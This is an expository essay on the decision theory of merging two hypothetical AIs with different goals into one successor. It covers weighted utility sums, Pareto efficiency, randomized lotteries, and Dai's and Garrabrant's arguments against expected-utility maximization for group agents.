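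So no r is larger than any s, and there is a number k that is at least as large as every r and no larger than any s. A trade that helps the staple AI raises u₂ by at most k for each unit of u₁ given up, and a trade that hurts it lowers u₂ by at least k for each unit of u₁ gained. Both kinds of trade therefore end on or below the line through P with slope −k, so P maximizes k·u₁ + u₂ over the whole feasible set. In one extreme case, P is the best feasible point for the paperclip AI and the frontier becomes vertical there, so no finite k is large enough. The supporting line is then vertical, and the weights on u₁ and u₂ are 1 and 0.

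For example, if we switch from the mixed universe to all staples, the paperclip AI loses 0.7 and the staple AI gains 0.3, so r is 3/7. If we switch to all paperclips instead, the paperclip AI gains 0.3 and the staple AI loses 0.7, so s is 7/3. Every k between 3/7 and 7/3 works, and these values correspond to the same weights as before, from 0.3 to 0.7.

An example in abramdemski's *Complete Class* (2018) shows why the proof needs mixtures. The options have payoffs (1, 10), (2, 2) and (10, 1). Neither of the other two is better than (2, 2) on both payoffs, but no weights select (2, 2), because one of the others always has a higher weighted sum. Here r is 8 and s is 1/8. A fair coin flip between the extreme options gives expected payoffs of (5.5, 5.5), so if the successor can flip coins, (2, 2) is not efficient and is not a counterexample. If it can't, the feasible set isn't convex and the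 proof fails.

The two numbers in abramdemski's example are one agent's payoffs in two possible states of the world. The complete class theorem in statistics uses the same geometry to show that if no other decision rule beats a given rule in every state, that rule must be optimal for some assignment of probabilities to the states. If people replace states, the probabilities become weights. The resemblance gives some support to Harsanyi's comparison of weights with subjective probabilities, although abramdemski warns that things with similar derivations need not be the same.

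With three or more parties, a single exchange rate can't cover every kind of trade. Nisan's *Proof of fungibility theorem* (2013) instead compares two convex sets, the feasible set and the set of points that are at least as good as P for every party. If P is efficient, the two sets meet only at P, and a hyperplane through P separates them. None of the hyperplane's weights is negative, because raising any party's utility from P leads to the side opposite the feasible set. The proof assumes a finite number of parties. It also doesn't guarantee that an efficient point exists, though one does if the feasible set is bounded and includes its boundary.

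A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* showed how the argument fails when the axes don't measure anyone's utility. Suppose you can have 1,000 units of food, 1,000 units of water, or 100 units of each, and you need both to live. A coin flip between the first two options gives you an expected 500 units of each, which is more than the third option provides. But the coin flip leaves you dead after about a day, while 100 units of each keep you alive for 100 days. Expected food and expected water are the wrong axes because neither is useful to you without the other. In a merger, the axes are the parties' expected utilities, and an expected-utility maximizer judges lotteries only by expected utility. The argument therefore has to assume that the parties maximize expected utility, but not that the successor does.

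### Critch's lemma, and weights of zero

Critch applies the argument to a machine that acts many times and observes its surroundings in between. The points on the graph are now whole policies, and the coordinates of a policy are the expected utilities that the two players assign to it. According to his lemma, a policy π is Pareto optimal if and only if there are non-negative weights, adding up to 1, for which no policy has a higher value of

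w₁·EU₁(π) + w₂·EU₂(π)

Each player calculates its expected utility with its own beliefs, so the lemma holds even for players who disagree about the facts.

His proof relies on the convexity that a single random draw at the start provides. If the machine drew again at every step, it could do much worse than the average of the two policies it was mixing. For example, it might keep switching between plans for a paperclip factory and a staple factory and never finish either one.

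The players must also not care about the random draw for its own sake. In the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*, one reader pointed out that someone might prefer a history in which Alice gets the last piece of candy after a coin flip to one in which she simply gets it. For such a person, the mixture is worth more than the average of its parts, and the convexity argument fails. The participants settled on assuming that the coin lies outside the world that the values are about, which removes the problem.

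Critch's lemma allows a weight of zero because it uses the lenient definition of Pareto optimality, and a successor that gives one utility function zero weight can be wasteful. Suppose paperclip production leaves scrap metal that is useless for paperclips but good enough for staples. The successor can throw it away and reach (1, 0), or use it and reach (1, 0.2). With weights of 1 and 0, both choices have a weighted sum of 1, so the successor may throw the scrap away. On the graph, the supporting line is vertical and touches the feasible set along the segment from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2).

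Even a tiny positive weight for the staple AI prevents this. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, using the scrap is worth 0.992 and throwing it away is worth 0.99. In general, a choice that maximizes a weighted sum whose weights are all positive is efficient in the stricter sense, because any change that helped one party without hurting any other would raise the sum.

Some efficient choices, however, are optimal only if one party has zero weight. Suppose that the successor picks a number p between 0 and 1, and that the first party loses p² and the second loses (1 − p)². Choosing p = 0 is efficient, since any other choice hurts the first party. But a successor with weights w₁ and w₂ chooses p = w₂/(w₁ + w₂), which is above 0 whenever the second party has any weight. The commenter jessicata used losses of this form, in an example about forecasting a coin flip, to correct abramdemski's claim that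 the weights are always positive, and abramdemski accepted the correction. Zero weights are needed only when the frontier is curved. If the feasible set has a finite number of corners, as in the running example, every strictly efficient point has positive weights.

The successor can serve one party first without wasting anything if it breaks ties in the other party's favour. Another commenter, cousin_it, suggested giving a merged AI a second weighted sum that it uses only when several options tie on the first. An AI that maximizes the paperclip AI's utility and breaks ties in favour of the staple AI would use the scrap, and it would still choose 0 in the example with p.

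### One set of weights for every decision

The weights apply to the successor's policy as a whole, and an efficient successor can't change them from one decision to the next. Suppose it has two planets to allocate, and each AI's utility is the sum of what it gets from each planet. The first planet would give the paperclip AI 3 or the staple AI 2, and the second would give the paperclip AI 2 or the staple AI 3.

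Suppose a successor counts the staple AI's utility double when it allocates the first planet and the paperclip AI's double when it allocates the second. The first planet is worth 3 to the paperclip AI and 2 to the staple AI, so the successor compares 3 with 2 × 2 = 4 and gives the planet to the staple AI. The second is worth 2 to the paperclip AI and 3 to the staple AI, so the successor compares 2 × 2 = 4 with 3 and gives the planet to the paperclip AI. Each AI ends up with 2. With equal weights, the paperclip AI would get the first planet and the staple AI the second, and each would have 3.

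Each decision looks efficient by itself, since no other way to allocate the same planet would help one AI without hurting the other, but together they are wasteful. For the first planet the successor gives up 3 units of the paperclip AI's utility to get 2 for the staple AI, and for the second it gives up 3 of the staple AI's to get 2 for the paperclip AI, so each AI ends up 1 unit worse off than if both decisions had been reversed. Nisan describes the ratio of two weights as a price at which to trade one value for another, and a successor that changes this ratio from one decision to the next can leave both AIs worse off.

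The supporting line explains why this is general. An efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' total utilities. If the decisions don't affect one another, that sum has one term for each decision, and the only way to maximize it is to maximize every term with the same weights. In most real cases, a decision does affect later ones, and the machine learns along the way. Critch proves that if the parties have the same beliefs, an efficient policy still maximizes the expected value of the same weighted sum at every step, given what the machine has observed so far. The abstract of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) attributes this result to Harsanyi's theorem, although the unanimity proof alone would not establish it for a successor that might not maximize expected utility.

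Giving each party more say in the matters that concern it most can lead an AI to choose an option that every party likes less, though the rule can seem fair. A comment on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives an example. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. Because the diseases mostly affect different sexes, an AI counts Alice's opinion double on breast cancer and Bob's double on prostate cancer. It then values the prostate cure at 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cure at 30 + 150 = 180, so it chooses the prostate cure, although both of them prefer the other. Their utilities already include how much each disease matters to them, so the extra weighting only distorts the comparison.

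A successor also has to handle decisions that it may never face. Under the same post, a reader asked how a maximin rule, which chooses whatever is best for the worst-off party, could fail to be efficient. The reply was an example with two agents, x and y, and three outcomes:

| Outcome | Utility for x | Utility for y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 |

The AI is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or a choice between B and C. An AI that follows maximin chooses B in both cases, since A and C each leave one agent with 0, so each agent gets a utility of 1. An AI that maximizes the sum chooses A in the first case and C in the second, which gives each agent an even chance of 4 or 0 and so an expected utility of 2. Before they know which choice the AI will face, both agents prefer the AI that maximizes the sum.

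The example works only if the agents can bind themselves in advance. Once x learns that the choice is between A and B, x would rather have the maximin AI, which would give x 1 instead of 0. Parties to a merger do bind themselves in advance when they hand over everything they control. The example also depends on maximin judging each case separately. If it compared whole policies by their expected utilities, it would choose A in the first case and C in the second, the same policy as maximizing the sum. That policy gives the worse-off agent 2, while choosing B both times gives 1 and the two other policies give 0.5.

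### Describing a choice and producing it

One objection is that a successor could choose an efficient policy without using weights, which would appear only afterwards, when somebody drew a line through the result. On abramdemski's post, jessicata argued that the theorem shows how to rationalize any efficient outcome as the maximum of a weighted sum, which does not mean that a weighted sum generated it. Her example was Nash bargaining, which chooses the feasible point with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. abramdemski basically agreed.

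In the comments on *A fungibility theorem*, Wei Dai stated the objection more precisely. He treated a decision procedure as a function that takes a feasible set and returns one member of it. A procedure can return an efficient point every time and still not be equivalent to maximizing any single weighted sum, because the weights that make its choice optimal may differ from one feasible set to another.

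The weights that match Nash bargaining depend on the payoffs available. Suppose that both AIs get 0 without a deal, and that the successor can only make all paperclips, worth (1, 0), make all staples, worth (0, 1), or choose between them at random. Nash bargaining recommends a fair coin, which gives (0.5, 0.5), and this maximizes the weighted sum of the two utilities only if the weights are one half each. Now suppose instead that all paperclips would be worth 4 to the paperclip AI. Nash bargaining still recommends a fair coin, which now gives (2, 0.5), but this maximizes the weighted sum only if the weights are 0.2 for the paperclip AI and 0.8 for the staple AI.

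Nisan replied that the objection disappears if the agent has probabilities for the situations it might face, because it then makes a single choice, the choice of a policy. If the two situations are equally likely, Nash bargaining in each one gives the paperclip AI 1.25 and the staple AI 0.5 on average. A successor that makes staples in the first situation and paperclips in the second gives them 2 and 0.5, so the paperclip AI gains and the staple AI loses nothing. Nash bargaining once at the start over whole policies selects this second policy, which also maximizes the equally weighted sum of the two AIs' utilities.

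The reply shows that an efficient procedure has to be applied to the policy as a whole, but it doesn't show that the procedure must use weights. Dai's side of the discussion pointed out that different starting probabilities would lead Nash bargaining to different weights, so it still differs from maximizing a fixed sum. One comment noted that the parties would have to work out the frontier, find the bargaining solution, read the weights off the frontier's slope at that point, and build an AI that maximizes the weighted sum, which would then find the solution they already had. They could instead build an AI that carries out the bargain directly. A comment under *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* compared the claim that every efficient method reduces to a weighted sum with the claim that every computation whose output is an integer above 1 reduces to multiplying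 primes.

Nisan and Dai eventually agreed that part of their dispute was about the distinction between having a policy that maximizes a function and running an algorithm that calculates expected values. An agent can do the first without the second. In a merger, the efficiency argument therefore restricts what the successor does but not how it works inside. That is enough for parties who worry only about waste, since they will judge the successor by what it does.

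Building in the weights is still useful in practice because the parties can't write down in advance what a successor should do in every situation, and fixed weights let it decide each case as it arises. Choosing sensible weights requires some knowledge of the frontier, but often not much. In the running example, any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 for the paperclip AI leads to the mixed universe. A commenter on Nisan's post made a similar point about two people buying a lottery ticket together, who need only a rough estimate of the weights unless two tickets are nearly tied.

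Exact ties are harder to handle. In the first of the two bargaining situations, weights of one half assign the same value to making all paperclips, making all staples and every lottery between them. A successor given only those weights could make only paperclips, leaving the staple AI with nothing even though it had bargained for an even chance.

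## Why a fixed compromise can fail and a lottery may be needed

The parties can avoid a tie between all paperclips and all staples if both like some fixed compromise well enough. If each AI values the mixed universe at 0.7, for example, a successor will make it for a wide range of weights, without a coin flip. But 0.7 was only an assumption. If each AI values the mixed universe below 0.5, no weights will lead a successor to make it.

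### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose each AI values the mixed universe at m, and the successor gives weight w to the paperclip AI's utility and 1 − w to the staple AI's. The successor then values the mixed universe at wm + (1 − w)m, which is m for any w, while it values all paperclips at w and all staples at 1 − w. It therefore makes the mixed universe only if neither w nor 1 − w is larger than m, so w must lie between 1 − m and m.

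The range for w is 0.3 to 0.7 when m is 0.7, and 0.4 to 0.6 when m is 0.6. When m is 0.5, the range contains only w = 0.5, and the successor is indifferent between all three outcomes. When m is below 0.5, the range is empty, because either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5.

Suppose that m is 0.4. The mixed universe is still efficient among the certain outcomes, because switching to all paperclips or all staples would lower the other AI's utility by 0.4, and ruin is worse for both. But on the graph, the point (0.4, 0.4) lies below the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A fair coin between the two pure outcomes gives each AI an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer it to the compromise. They also prefer any biased coin that picks paperclips with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

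So the successor has good reason to reject the mixed universe. But with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, it makes only paperclips, and the staple AI gets 0, which is worse for it than either the coin flip or the compromise.

To test whether some lottery between the two AIs' favourite outcomes is better for both than a fixed compromise, we can scale each AI's utility to be 1 for its own favourite and 0 for the other's. Let the compromise be worth x to the first AI and y to the second. If x + y is less than 1, some lottery is better for both, because we can choose a probability p of the first AI's favourite that is greater than x while 1 − p is greater than y. For example, a compromise worth 0.7 and 0.2 is worse for both AIs than a lottery with a 75% chance of the first AI's favourite. If x + y is more than 1, no lottery between the favourites is better for both. The test doesn't require comparing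 one AI's satisfaction with the other's, because each number comes from a single AI's preferences.

The same gap appears in research on machines that pursue several objectives at once. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrates it with a set of policies in which some efficient ones lie off the boundary of the convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains all the points), so no weights select them. *Fairness without Regret* (2019) gives an example in which one student must be admitted. Amy, Bob, Isa and Zac are all Pareto-optimal, but no positive weight makes Isa the best choice.

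According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), weighted sums reach every policy that is efficient in Critch's lenient sense if the machine may randomize, but they can miss some if it may not. In the merger, allowing randomization means that the mixed universe with m = 0.4 is no longer efficient, and the weighted sum no longer misses anything the parties should want.

### Dai's 60% example

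Dai's message of September 2008 describes an extreme case in which each of two AIs gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. An even split gives both AIs 0, and a split of 60% to 40% gives one AI 1 and the other 0. Every certain outcome leaves at least one AI with 0, because they can't both get 60%. This requires a threshold above one half, since an even split would fully satisfy both AIs if 50% were enough.

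Dai checked what the successor from his July proposal would do here. It gets 1 if it reaches either 60% paperclips or 60% staples. It can't do both, and it may fail at whichever it tries, so it pursues the goal with the higher chance of success, even if the difference is tiny.

Suppose the successor would have a 90% chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it pursued paperclips and a 91% chance of reaching the staple goal if it pursued staples. With equal weights, it always pursues staples, and the paperclip AI's chance falls to zero because of a one-percentage-point difference. If the AIs know these chances before the merger, the paperclip AI will refuse to take part. Changing the weights only changes which AI refuses. The two goals tie when the paperclip AI's weight is about 0.503. Above that weight the successor always pursues paperclips, and below it the successor always pursues staples.

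Dai concluded that the AI with the worse chance should agree to merge only if the merger gives it close to a 50% chance of success, measured by its original utility function. A successor that flips a fair coin and then pursues the winning goal gives the paperclip AI 0.45 and the staple AI 0.455.

The figure of 50% is reasonable for two AIs of about equal strength, but what an AI should accept depends on what it can expect without a deal. Suppose the alternative is a war that each AI has a 30% chance of winning, with a 40% chance that both are ruined. Each AI then expects a utility of 0.3 if they don't merge. Any lottery that picks paperclips with a probability between about 0.34 and 0.67 gives both more than that. A successor that maximizes a weighted sum gives one of them 0, so that AI would rather fight. If the parties consider only successors of this kind, they may end up in a war that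 both would have preferred to avoid.

The paperclip AI and the staple AI would each prefer certain success to the coin flip, but no certain outcome is acceptable to both. Dai traced the difficulty to the rule that the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so an expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a coin flip between two outcomes to the one it ranks higher. Dai's message suggests that a successor with such a preference would be irrational by the usual standard, but whether it would be is a separate dispute.

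### Returns to resources

Dai's threshold and the number m both depend on how much an AI values part of the universe compared with all of it. Suppose the successor can give any share s of the universe to the paperclip AI and the remaining 1 − s to the staple AI. An AI has diminishing returns if each additional bit of the universe is worth less to it than the last, and increasing returns if each is worth more.

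Consider three possible utility functions: s², which has increasing returns; s, which is linear; and √s, which has diminishing returns. All three are 0 at a share of nothing and 1 at a share of everything. If both AIs have the same one, an even split gives each of them

- 0.5² = 0.25 with increasing returns
- 0.5 with linear returns
- √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with diminishing returns

A fair lottery over the whole universe gives each AI an expected utility of 0.5 in all three cases, because each ends up with utility 1 or 0, whatever the shape of the curve in between. So two AIs with utility s² both prefer the lottery to the even split, two with utility √s both prefer the split, and two with linear utility are indifferent.

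The same is true of uneven divisions. If the paperclip AI gets 70% of the universe, increasing returns give the two AIs utilities of 0.49 and 0.09. A lottery with a 70% chance of paperclips would give them expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.3. With diminishing returns, the 70% division gives them 0.84 and 0.55, so the lottery is worse for both.

With linear returns, the frontier of divisions made without a lottery is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With diminishing returns it bulges outward, and for √s it is a quarter of a circle. With increasing returns it sags toward the origin, so only a lottery can reach the straight line above it. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), which studies trade-offs between a decision-maker's performance and fairness, proves more generally that randomizing enlarges the frontier if and only if the frontier without randomness curves toward the origin somewhere.

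These curves describe attitudes to risk as well as preferences for paperclips. An AI with utility √s would rather have 30% of the universe for certain than a 50% chance of all of it, since √0.3 is about 0.55 and the gamble's expected utility is 0.5. An AI with utility s² would rather take the same gamble than have 70% for certain, since 0.7² is 0.49. In Dai's example, each AI's utility stays flat up to 60% of the universe, then jumps to its maximum. A goal that needs some minimum quantity of resources to succeed has this form, but it is unclear how often the parties to a merger would have such goals.

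### Weights are not shares

Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 usually don't give one AI 60% of the universe and the other 40%, and the actual split is sometimes drastically different.

With linear returns, the successor maximizes ws + (1 − w)(1 − s), where s is the paperclip AI's share of the universe and w is the weight on its utility. Moving one percentage point of the universe to the paperclip AI adds w points to this sum and subtracts 1 − w. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, every such move increases the sum, so the paperclip AI gets the whole universe.

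Increasing returns also lead the successor to give everything to one AI. If each AI's utility is s², where s is its share, and the weights are 0.6 for the paperclip AI and 0.4 for the other, the successor values a 60/40 split at only 0.28 and giving everything to the paperclip AI at 0.6. With equal weights it still gives everything to one AI, because that is worth 0.5 and an even split is worth 0.25.

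With diminishing returns, the successor does divide the universe. It keeps moving resources to the paperclip AI until the weighted gain from the next bit equals the weighted loss to the staple AI. The function √s rises at a rate of 1/(2√s), so the two are equal when

w / √s = (1 − w) / √(1 − s)

which, after squaring and rearranging, becomes

s / (1 − s) = (w / (1 − w))²

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the right side is 2.25, so the paperclip AI gets 2.25/3.25, or about 69% of the universe.

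If each AI's utility is the logarithm of its share, the successor gives each AI a share equal to its weight. The derivative of ln s is 1/s, so the weighted sum of utilities is largest when w/s = (1 − w)/(1 − s), where s is the paperclip AI's share and w is its weight. The solution is s = w, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the paperclip AI 60%. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an AI with this utility function would reject any lottery that might leave it with nothing.

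| Utility of a share s | Even split, for each AI | Fair lottery, for each AI | Paperclip AI's share at weights 0.51 and 0.49 | Paperclip AI's share at weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s² | 0.25 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| √s | 0.71 | 0.5 | 52% | 69% |
| ln s | −0.69 | minus infinity | 51% | 60% |

As returns get closer to linear, the compromise shifts gradually from dividing the universe to giving it all to one AI. If both AIs have utility s to the power 0.9, which is almost linear, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the paperclip AI about 98% of the universe. Mistakes in the weights also matter more as returns approach linear. If a weight should be one half, an error of 0.01 moves 2% of the universe when utility is √s, but gives the whole universe to one AI when utility is linear.

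Equal weights do not always produce equal shares either. Suppose that the paperclip AI's utility is s, its share of the universe, and that the staple AI has diminishing returns, with utility √(1 − s). At equal weights, the successor gives the staple AI more resources only while the staple AI's utility rises faster than the paperclip AI's falls, which is until the staple AI has a quarter of the universe. The paperclip AI gets the rest. An even split would require weights of about 0.41 for the paperclip AI and 0.59 for the staple AI.

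The ratio of two weights is the rate at which the merged AI trades one party's utility for the other's, as in *A fungibility theorem*, and this explains the pattern. How many trades are worth making at that rate depends on how quickly returns diminish, which can't be determined from the weights alone. So parties who care about shares should first agree on an outcome and then calculate the weights that lead to it, if any do.

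### Flat frontiers

Linear returns lead to a tie like the one between all paperclips and all staples. Every division of the universe is efficient, but an even split is optimal only if the weights are equal. With equal weights, the successor values every division at 0.5, so it has no reason to prefer the even split.

Trade can make a frontier completely flat. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, this happens when two people, Alice and Bob, each have enough of some resource to compensate the other for any change of plan. Two well-known bargaining rules, Nash bargaining and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, then recommend the same point on the frontier. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of the largest gain each could hope for. In this case, both rules amount to producing the largest possible surplus and splitting it equally.

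For example, suppose the two AIs have linear returns, and that without a deal the paperclip AI would expect 0.3 and the staple AI 0.1. Together they can get 1, so the surplus is 0.6, and splitting it equally gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If both had expected 0.1 without a deal, they would get 0.5 each. The weights are one half in both cases. The paperclip AI's stronger position affects only which of the tied divisions the parties agree on, and a successor that knows only the weights would have no record of that position.

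Lotteries create flat frontiers too. When m is 0.4, the frontier consists of the lotteries between all paperclips and all staples, which form a straight line. All the outcomes in an efficient lottery must have the same weighted sum under the weights that support it. Otherwise the successor could raise the total by shifting probability from an outcome with a lower sum to one with a higher sum, and the lottery would not be optimal under those weights. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) gives a version of this result, due to Carroll, for agents who only rank the outcomes. A lottery is efficient exactly when there are utility functions that fit the rankings and under which every outcome in the lottery maximizes the sum of the agents' utilities.

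So whether a lottery is efficient depends on which outcomes it contains, not on their probabilities. When m is 0.4, a 90% chance of paperclips and a 10% chance of staples is as efficient as a fair coin flip between them. The parties therefore have to agree on the probabilities separately from the weights.

*On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries* (2023) gives an algorithm for finding a lottery that is both Pareto-optimal and envy-free when a small, fixed number of agents divide goods. The algorithm computes the convex hull of all possible combinations of utilities and goes through the flat faces that make up its frontier, each identified by a set of weights. On each face, it searches for an envy-free lottery, meaning one in which no agent would prefer another agent's prospects to its own.

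The tie-breaking sum that cousin_it suggested under abramdemski's post was one step in a recipe for reaching any point on the frontier. Single weighted sums reach its corners, and tie-breaking reaches some points at the ends of flat parts. To reach the remaining points on the flat parts, the parties choose at random which of these functions to give the merged AI. jessicata asked why tie-breaking was necessary, since any point on a flat face is a mixture of the face's corners. cousin_it replied, and jessicata agreed, that a frontier can pass smoothly from flat to curved, and that no single weighted sum then picks out the point where they meet.

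For example, the paperclip AI could have linear returns, while the staple AI's utility equals its share t up to one half and t − (t − 0.5)² above that, so its returns diminish gradually past one half. If the staple AI's weight is slightly below one half, it gets nothing. If its weight is slightly above one half, it gets a little more than half of the universe. With equal weights, the successor is indifferent between all divisions that give the staple AI half or less. No weights make the even split the only optimal division, but the successor will choose it if the weights are equal and it breaks ties in the staple AI's favour. A lottery would not help, because the even split is not a mixture of any other feasible points.

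*"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020) proves that if the feasible set is convex and includes its boundary, the efficient points are exactly those that maximize one weighted sum, then a second among the points that tie on the first, and so on. The theorem covers the whole frontier, but it doesn't single out a point in the middle of a flat part. With linear returns, for example, any second sum with unequal weights would move the successor from the even split to one of the extremes.

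The paper also shows that each efficient point maximizes some concave function made of flat pieces. Such a function can pick a point in the middle. For example, take the smaller of 2u₁ + u₂ and u₁ + 2u₂. With linear returns, an even split scores 1.5 and each extreme scores 1, so the function picks the even split. But a successor that used this score as its utility function would sometimes choose an option that both AIs consider worse. It would value a 70% chance of the even split, with ruin otherwise, at 1.05, and a fair coin between all paperclips and all staples at 1. It would therefore choose the first, which gives each AI 0.35, over the second, which gives each 0.5. A rule that the successor uses only to break exact ties in the weighted sum does not cause this problem.

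### How many outcomes the lottery needs

For n parties, a lottery over at most n outcomes can reach any efficient point. Two AIs therefore need at most a biased coin flip between two outcomes, which is easier to negotiate and check than a lottery over hundreds.

Any lottery can be replaced by one that gives all n parties the same expected utilities and uses at most n + 1 of the same outcomes, as a proof in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) shows. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory published in 1911. In the form given by Weisstein in *Carathéodory's Fundamental Theorem*, any point in the convex hull of a set in n dimensions is a mixture of at most n + 1 points of the set. The theorem applies here because the graph of the parties' utilities has one dimension for each party.

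Efficiency reduces the number of policies needed by one more. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for a machine that acts repeatedly and has K different costs to keep low. Every efficient point lies on a face of the feasible set with at most K − 1 dimensions, so by Carathéodory's theorem it can be reached by mixing at most K policies. They also show that any rule that always favours a lower cost, when the others stay the same, chooses an efficient point. The limit therefore also applies when the parties strike a bargain by such a rule instead of by weights.

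This is because the probabilities in a lottery with more than n + 1 outcomes can be changed without affecting any party's expected utility. The changes must satisfy n + 1 equations: they must add up to zero, and each of the n parties' expected utilities must stay the same. With more than n + 1 outcomes, there are more unknowns than equations, so some nonzero change is possible. Continuing that change in the same direction eventually reduces one outcome's probability to zero, and that outcome can be removed.

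If the lottery is efficient, one of the equations is redundant. All its outcomes have the same weighted sum of utilities, so shifting probability among them doesn't change the weighted sum of expected utilities. At least one party has positive weight, and if every other party's expected utility stays the same, that party's must too. That leaves n equations, so the parties can keep removing outcomes until at most n remain.

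For example, two AIs with linear returns might agree on a 40% chance of all paperclips, a 40% chance of all staples and a 20% chance of an even split. They can drop the even split and raise each of the other two chances to 50%, and each AI's expected utility stays at 0.5.

A lottery may need a third outcome to reach an inefficient point. When m is 0.4, a 20% chance of paperclips, a 30% chance of staples and a 50% chance of ruin gives the point (0.2, 0.3), which no lottery over only two outcomes can reach. Parties who want an efficient result would never choose that point.

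A lottery can be useful even when there is a good fixed compromise, and the compromise can be one of its outcomes. With m at 0.7, suppose the paperclip AI's bargaining position entitles it to an expected utility of 0.85. All paperclips would give it too much and the mixed universe too little, but a fair coin flip between them gives it 0.85 and gives the staple AI an expected utility of 0.35.

Sometimes n outcomes are necessary. If a thumbtack AI is added to Dai's example with the same 60% threshold, each certain outcome can satisfy only one of the three AIs, so a lottery over two outcomes leaves at least one AI with no chance. In other cases two outcomes are enough. Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI each value the mixed universe at 0.7, while the thumbtack AI values it at 0, and a universe of thumbtacks is worth 1 to the thumbtack AI and 0 to the others. An equal lottery over the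 three pure outcomes gives each AI 1/3, but a lottery with a 10/17 chance of the mixed universe and a 7/17 chance of thumbtacks gives each about 0.41.

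## The view that a merged AI need not maximize expected utility

A fair coin flip can be better for two AIs than any fixed compromise. But an expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a coin flip to both of its possible results, so if the paperclip AI and the staple AI want a successor that prefers the flip to all paperclips and also to all staples, that successor can't be an expected-utility maximizer. Several writers have concluded that expected-utility maximization is the wrong standard of rationality, at least for agents that act for a group.

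### Diamond's objection and Machina's mother

The economist Peter Diamond raised the problem in 1967, in a comment on Harsanyi's article. Suppose a benefit can go to only one of two people, A and B, and society is indifferent about which one gets it. Diamond thought society could still reasonably prefer tossing a coin to giving the benefit to A for certain, because the coin gives B a fair chance.

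Independence forbids this preference. If we mix each of the outcomes "A gets it" and "B gets it", half and half, with "A gets it", the first mixture is simply "A gets it" and the second is the fair coin. Society is indifferent between the two outcomes, so by independence it must be indifferent between the two mixtures. Diamond accepted the axiom for individuals, who may care only about how things turn out, but not for society, which also cares about how it makes the choice. Harsanyi disagreed, arguing in a 1975 reply that choices affecting other people call for at least as much rationality as private ones.

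The economist Mark Machina gave the best-known version in 1989. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Suppose the coin favours Abigail. Benjamin can then argue that his mother should toss again, because she prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat for certain, and that is the choice she now faces. She refuses, because he has already had his chance.

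A defender of expected utility can say that the mother's outcomes are described too coarsely. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother said so" are different outcomes, and if the mother values the first more highly, she can toss the coin and still maximize expected utility. This is plausible for a mother who cares about fairness. But if an agent may count its own way of deciding as part of the outcome, it can justify almost any pattern of choices, and the axioms rule out very little.

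The reply fits a merger badly in any case. Neither the paperclip AI nor the staple AI values a fair procedure. They agree to the coin flip because each can refuse a worse deal, which is a bargaining reason rather than Diamond's moral one.

### Dai's argument from bargaining

In 2008, Dai generalized from his 60% example. He suggested that decision theory developed as a theory of individuals, whereas AIs may have to represent the interests of groups, either because they result from mergers or because someone designed them to serve a whole society. If so, nobody should expect advanced AIs to obey the standard axioms, and the definition of rationality needs to be broader.

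In 2013 he described the point as a conflict between axioms, in the discussion under *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. He added to Mennen's conditions a requirement that the AI leave nobody with a lower expected utility than they would have had without it. In his example, each of two agents gets a utility of 1 if at least 90% of the universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. Without the AI they would probably fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning.

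No certain outcome can satisfy both agents, since 90% for one leaves at most 10% for the other. At least one of them therefore gets 0, less than the 0.3 it expects from fighting. A fair lottery gives each of them 0.5, and any lottery that gives each agent at least a 30% chance, with no chance of ruin, meets the new requirement. The AI must therefore rank some lottery above both of its outcomes, which an expected-utility maximizer cannot do.

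One reader thought the added requirement unreasonable, because a kidnapper who gets much of his utility from keeping a slave would be worse off if the AI freed the slave, and that is no reason for the AI not to do so. Another accepted that some agents would lose out, and expected that real people, given time to reflect, would not have such all-or-nothing goals. Dai answered that the designers of an AI built for altruistic purposes may decide whose losses matter, but if the AI is the result of a bargain, anyone with the power to stop the project has to expect at least as much from it as from stopping it. In a merger between two AIs, both parties have that power, so the kidnapper example is a weak objection in that case.

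Dai also pointed out that the problem doesn't depend on this requirement. Fairness concerns, whether they come from bargaining or from people who value fairness for itself, can put the most preferred point on a flat part of the frontier, where no weighted sum ranks it above all its neighbours. He described this as standard rationality failing to be "closed under bargaining".

### Garrabrant's case against independence

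Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the mathematical foundations of agency, goes further and rejects the independence axiom itself. He proposes that an agent with several sets of preferences should rank lotteries by a geometric mean. It first calculates the expected utility of the lottery for each set of preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then takes the geometric mean of the results. For two parties that count equally, the score is

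√(EU₁(L) · EU₂(L))

Making only paperclips scores √(1 × 0) = 0, and so does making only staples. A fair coin flip between the two scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. An agent that follows this rule strictly prefers the coin flip to either outcome, which is what the parties in Dai's example need.

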